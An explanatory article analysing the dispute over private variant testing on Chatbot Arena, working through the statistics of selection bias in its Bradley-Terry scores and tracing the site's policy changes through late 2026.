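Hardt doesn't expect the old stability to last. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. One reason he gives in his essay is that language models train on huge collections of internet text, so a worse model can rank higher because it happened to see more material like the test. Another is that current benchmarks often combine many tasks into one ranking, and in some of these benchmarks, adding weak models can change the order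 of the strongest ones. For the first problem, he suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. That would make the comparison fairer but wouldn't reduce the noise in a benchmark with 500 tasks.

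## The dispute over private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers can test unreleased models privately on Chatbot Arena and then decide which one to release. This selection can inflate scores even though users write new prompts every day, which leaves no fixed test set to overfit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the practice had distorted the ranking. The site's operators, then called LMArena and now Arena, replied that the effect was minimal. Both sides published enough detail for us to check most of the arithmetic.

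### How votes become scores

Visitors who compare two anonymous answers on the site can vote for either one or declare a tie. To allow for stronger and weaker opponents, the site fits the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a single strength. If models A and B have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that A wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A model 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time, and one 17 points ahead should win 52%. The published scores are those that make the recorded votes most probable.

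The number of votes determines how noisy a score is. When two equal models are compared in 3,000 votes, the share of wins has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Near even odds, one percentage point corresponds to about seven points of score, so the score has a standard error of 6.3 points. With $n$ votes, the standard error of the score is $347.4/\sqrt n$.

### Twenty-seven private variants

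Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its models in the ranking. They learned of the private tests after asking the operators why one of Cohere's models was getting so few votes.

To find out which companies were testing private models, the researchers collected 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each model to identify itself. They attributed 27 private models to Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta in a separate ranking for models that handle images, which brought Meta's total to 43. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them. For example, LMArena's own experimental routers mostly answered that they were ChatGPT.

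Singh and colleagues then simulated a company that tests many variants and publishes the best. The May 2025 version of their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, gives two figures for the gain. In the summary of findings, ten variants add about 100 points, but in the main text and an appendix, 20 variants add about 50. Both can't be right, since a spread of scores that gives 20 variants a gain of 50 points would give ten variants only 41. The larger figure is probably left over from an earlier draft. The abstract of the version presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and Singh and colleagues' slides give no figure for the gain.

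"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a test on Chatbot Arena itself. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, entered under different names, scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the simulated gain. According to the operators, the original plot only showed the maximum of a growing number of normal variables with a mean of 1200, and the researchers had chosen the variance arbitrarily. A larger variance would have produced a larger gain, regardless of what happened on the site. The operators' own simulation, based on real Arena data, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. They add that this bias "quickly goes to zero" as new users vote.

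The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the plot mixes real differences between variants with chance errors in measuring them. The operators see no problem with the real differences, because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

Chatbot Arena's operators say the gap between the two identical copies is within the expected noise because the confidence intervals overlap. They also deny favoring large companies. They say that their rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew about the option. Both accounts could be true, because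 an option open to everyone can still be used mainly by companies with many variants to test.

The operators also argue that developers can't choose which score to disclose because the ranking shows only the score of the model they release, according to Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*. This defense is weak because a developer with several nearly equal variants can release the one with the luckiest score.

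Part of the dispute comes from differing definitions of an open model. The operators object to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and say the correct share for open models is 40.9%. Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models at 8.9% of the data and count models with public weights but restrictive licenses separately, at 29.7%. Together they make up 38.6%, close to the operators' figure.

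### How large the bias is

If 50 equally good variants receive 3,000 votes each, the highest score is expected to exceed their true score by 2.25 standard errors of 6.3 points each, or about 14 points, through luck alone. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 for the same case in their appendix because they replace the expected maximum of 2.25 with its upper bound, $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. The calculation treats the variants' errors as independent, which is more reasonable here than on a fixed benchmark, where every variant answers the same questions.

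| Equally good variants | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

The operators' figure of 11 points is therefore about right. Ties may explain some of the difference from 14, since a tie counted as half a win adds less noise than a win or a loss. If a third of the votes were ties, the gain would be 11.6 points.

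A bias of 14 points would hardly matter to someone choosing a chatbot, because it corresponds to winning 52% of comparisons instead of 50%. But it can move a model up several places in a ranking where scores are close together. For example, four other models ranked between the two identical copies.

The 17-point gap between those copies could easily be noise. Their published margins of error are about 21 points either way, which implies standard errors near 11 points if they are 95% intervals. Errors that large would be expected from about 1,000 votes. Two identical models with such errors would differ by 12 points on average, and by 17 or more about 27% of the time. With 3,000 votes each, the standard errors would be about 6.3 points, and a gap of 17 or more would occur only about 6% of the time.

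The experiment confirms that scores are noisy, which the operators accept, but it doesn't show that private testing adds 17 points. A developer who publishes the better of two such copies gains about six points on average. The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model is harder to attribute to chance, because it is 2.2 standard errors and luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time.

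### Two different gains

Most of the disagreement disappears once we split the winner's lead over an average variant into a real part and a part due to noise. Singh and colleagues measured the whole lead, while the operators measured only the part due to noise, which is how far the winner's score exceeds its true score. The two measurements are the same only if the variants are equally good.

The following figures are for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

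| Standard deviation of the variants' true scores | Winner's lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 points | 0 | 14 |
| 5 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| 20 | 47 | 43 | 4 |

In their appendix, Singh and colleagues put the lead in the last case at about 56 points, call all of it bias, and warn that this bias remains however many votes come in. The lead does remain, but with unlimited votes the winner's score would equal its true strength, so none of the lead would be bias. Their simulated gain of 50 points from 20 variants would also be mostly real. At 3,000 votes per variant, about 47 of those points would be real and three would be luck.

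The operators' estimate of the effect of luck is, if anything, too high when the variants really differ in quality. But a ranking can still be unfair when the leading model is really better. In another of the simulations, a company whose models are weaker on average tests several and overtakes a company that submits only one. The ranking may then order the two released models correctly and still be weak evidence of which company generally builds better ones, because the second company might have found a stronger variant with the same number of tests.

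How much of Meta's gain was luck depends mainly on how much its 27 variants differed in actual quality. Singh and colleagues had no access to the variants' scores, and the operators' reply doesn't include them.

"Real" here also means only that Arena's voters prefer the model. In April 2025, the operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry. Anyone who downloaded Llama 4 because of the first entry's score got a different model, so even an accurate score would have misled them.

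Private testing may also help companies adapt to these voters, since it gives them more of the users' prompts. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data taken from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the share of comparisons won against the same rival model rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the gain didn't carry over. The operators object that a language model, not human voters, judged the ArenaHard answers. This is a good reason not to convert the result into Arena points, though it doesn't rule out a similar advantage with human voters.

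### How quickly fresh votes remove the bias

Votes cast after the developer has picked a winner are fresh data, but if the earlier votes stay in the calculation, the score is roughly an average of the two groups. After 3,000 private votes and $m$ fresh ones, the original bias is multiplied by

$$\frac{3000}{3000+m}.$$

The operators responded to the criticism with a plan to mark a model's score as "provisional" if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. At that point 60% of the bias would remain, or about 8.6 points for the best of 50 equal variants. The operators are right that the bias goes to zero as fresh votes accumulate, but getting it below one point would take about 40,000 of them.

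The threshold of ten models is also lenient. The best score among ten equal variants has about two-thirds of the bias of the best among 50, yet it would be unlabeled under this plan.

Dropping the private votes from the published score would remove the bias immediately. The score would be noisier, but with 2,000 fresh votes its total error would still be lower. For the best of 50 equal variants, the root-mean-square error is about 7.8 points with fresh votes alone and 9.3 with all 5,000 votes. The site can restrict which votes count toward a score. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records, without giving a reason, that in July 2026 the site recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in four of its rankings using only votes from July 1 onward.

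### Proposed reforms and the policy in late 2026

Singh and colleagues asked the operators for five changes:

- publish every score permanently, including those of private variants;
- cap the number of private variants, for example at three per company at a time;
- retire models at equal rates whether they are proprietary or open;
- choose models for comparison by how uncertain their scores are, not by who made them;
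- list every model that the site has retired.

The first would do the most to address selection bias. If all the scores were public, a reader would know $N$, could see how much the variants differ, and could shrink the winner's score accordingly. The cap would reduce the bias to about five points for three equal variants with 3,000 votes each. But a limit on simultaneous tests wouldn't stop a company from testing nine batches of three, one after another.

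The site has adopted the last proposal. A mid-2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models and promised to release all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. The site had dropped that promise by April 2026, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) said only that the site releases a fraction of its data.

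The rules on private testing have changed less. Arena's policy in force in late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple unreleased variants, subject to the site's capacity. Arena shares the results with them privately and then removes the models. The policy doesn't cap the number of variants or require anyone to disclose that number or publish the unreleased variants' scores. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model during testing, but once Arena starts testing a public model, it completes the test and publishes the score.

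The policy is stricter about substitutions like the one with Llama 4. A company that lets the public try a model on Arena before its official release must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. If the versions differ, Arena takes the model off the ranking until it has retested it.

Chatbot Arena introduced the warning label in September 2025, calling it "preliminary". The label applies to any model that its developer tested anonymously before release, so developers can no longer avoid it by testing ten variants or fewer. But the threshold of 2,000 fresh votes for removing the label is gone, and it now stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes. A score can appear on the ranking after as few as 1,000 votes, when the top score among 27 equally good variants would be about 22 points too high.
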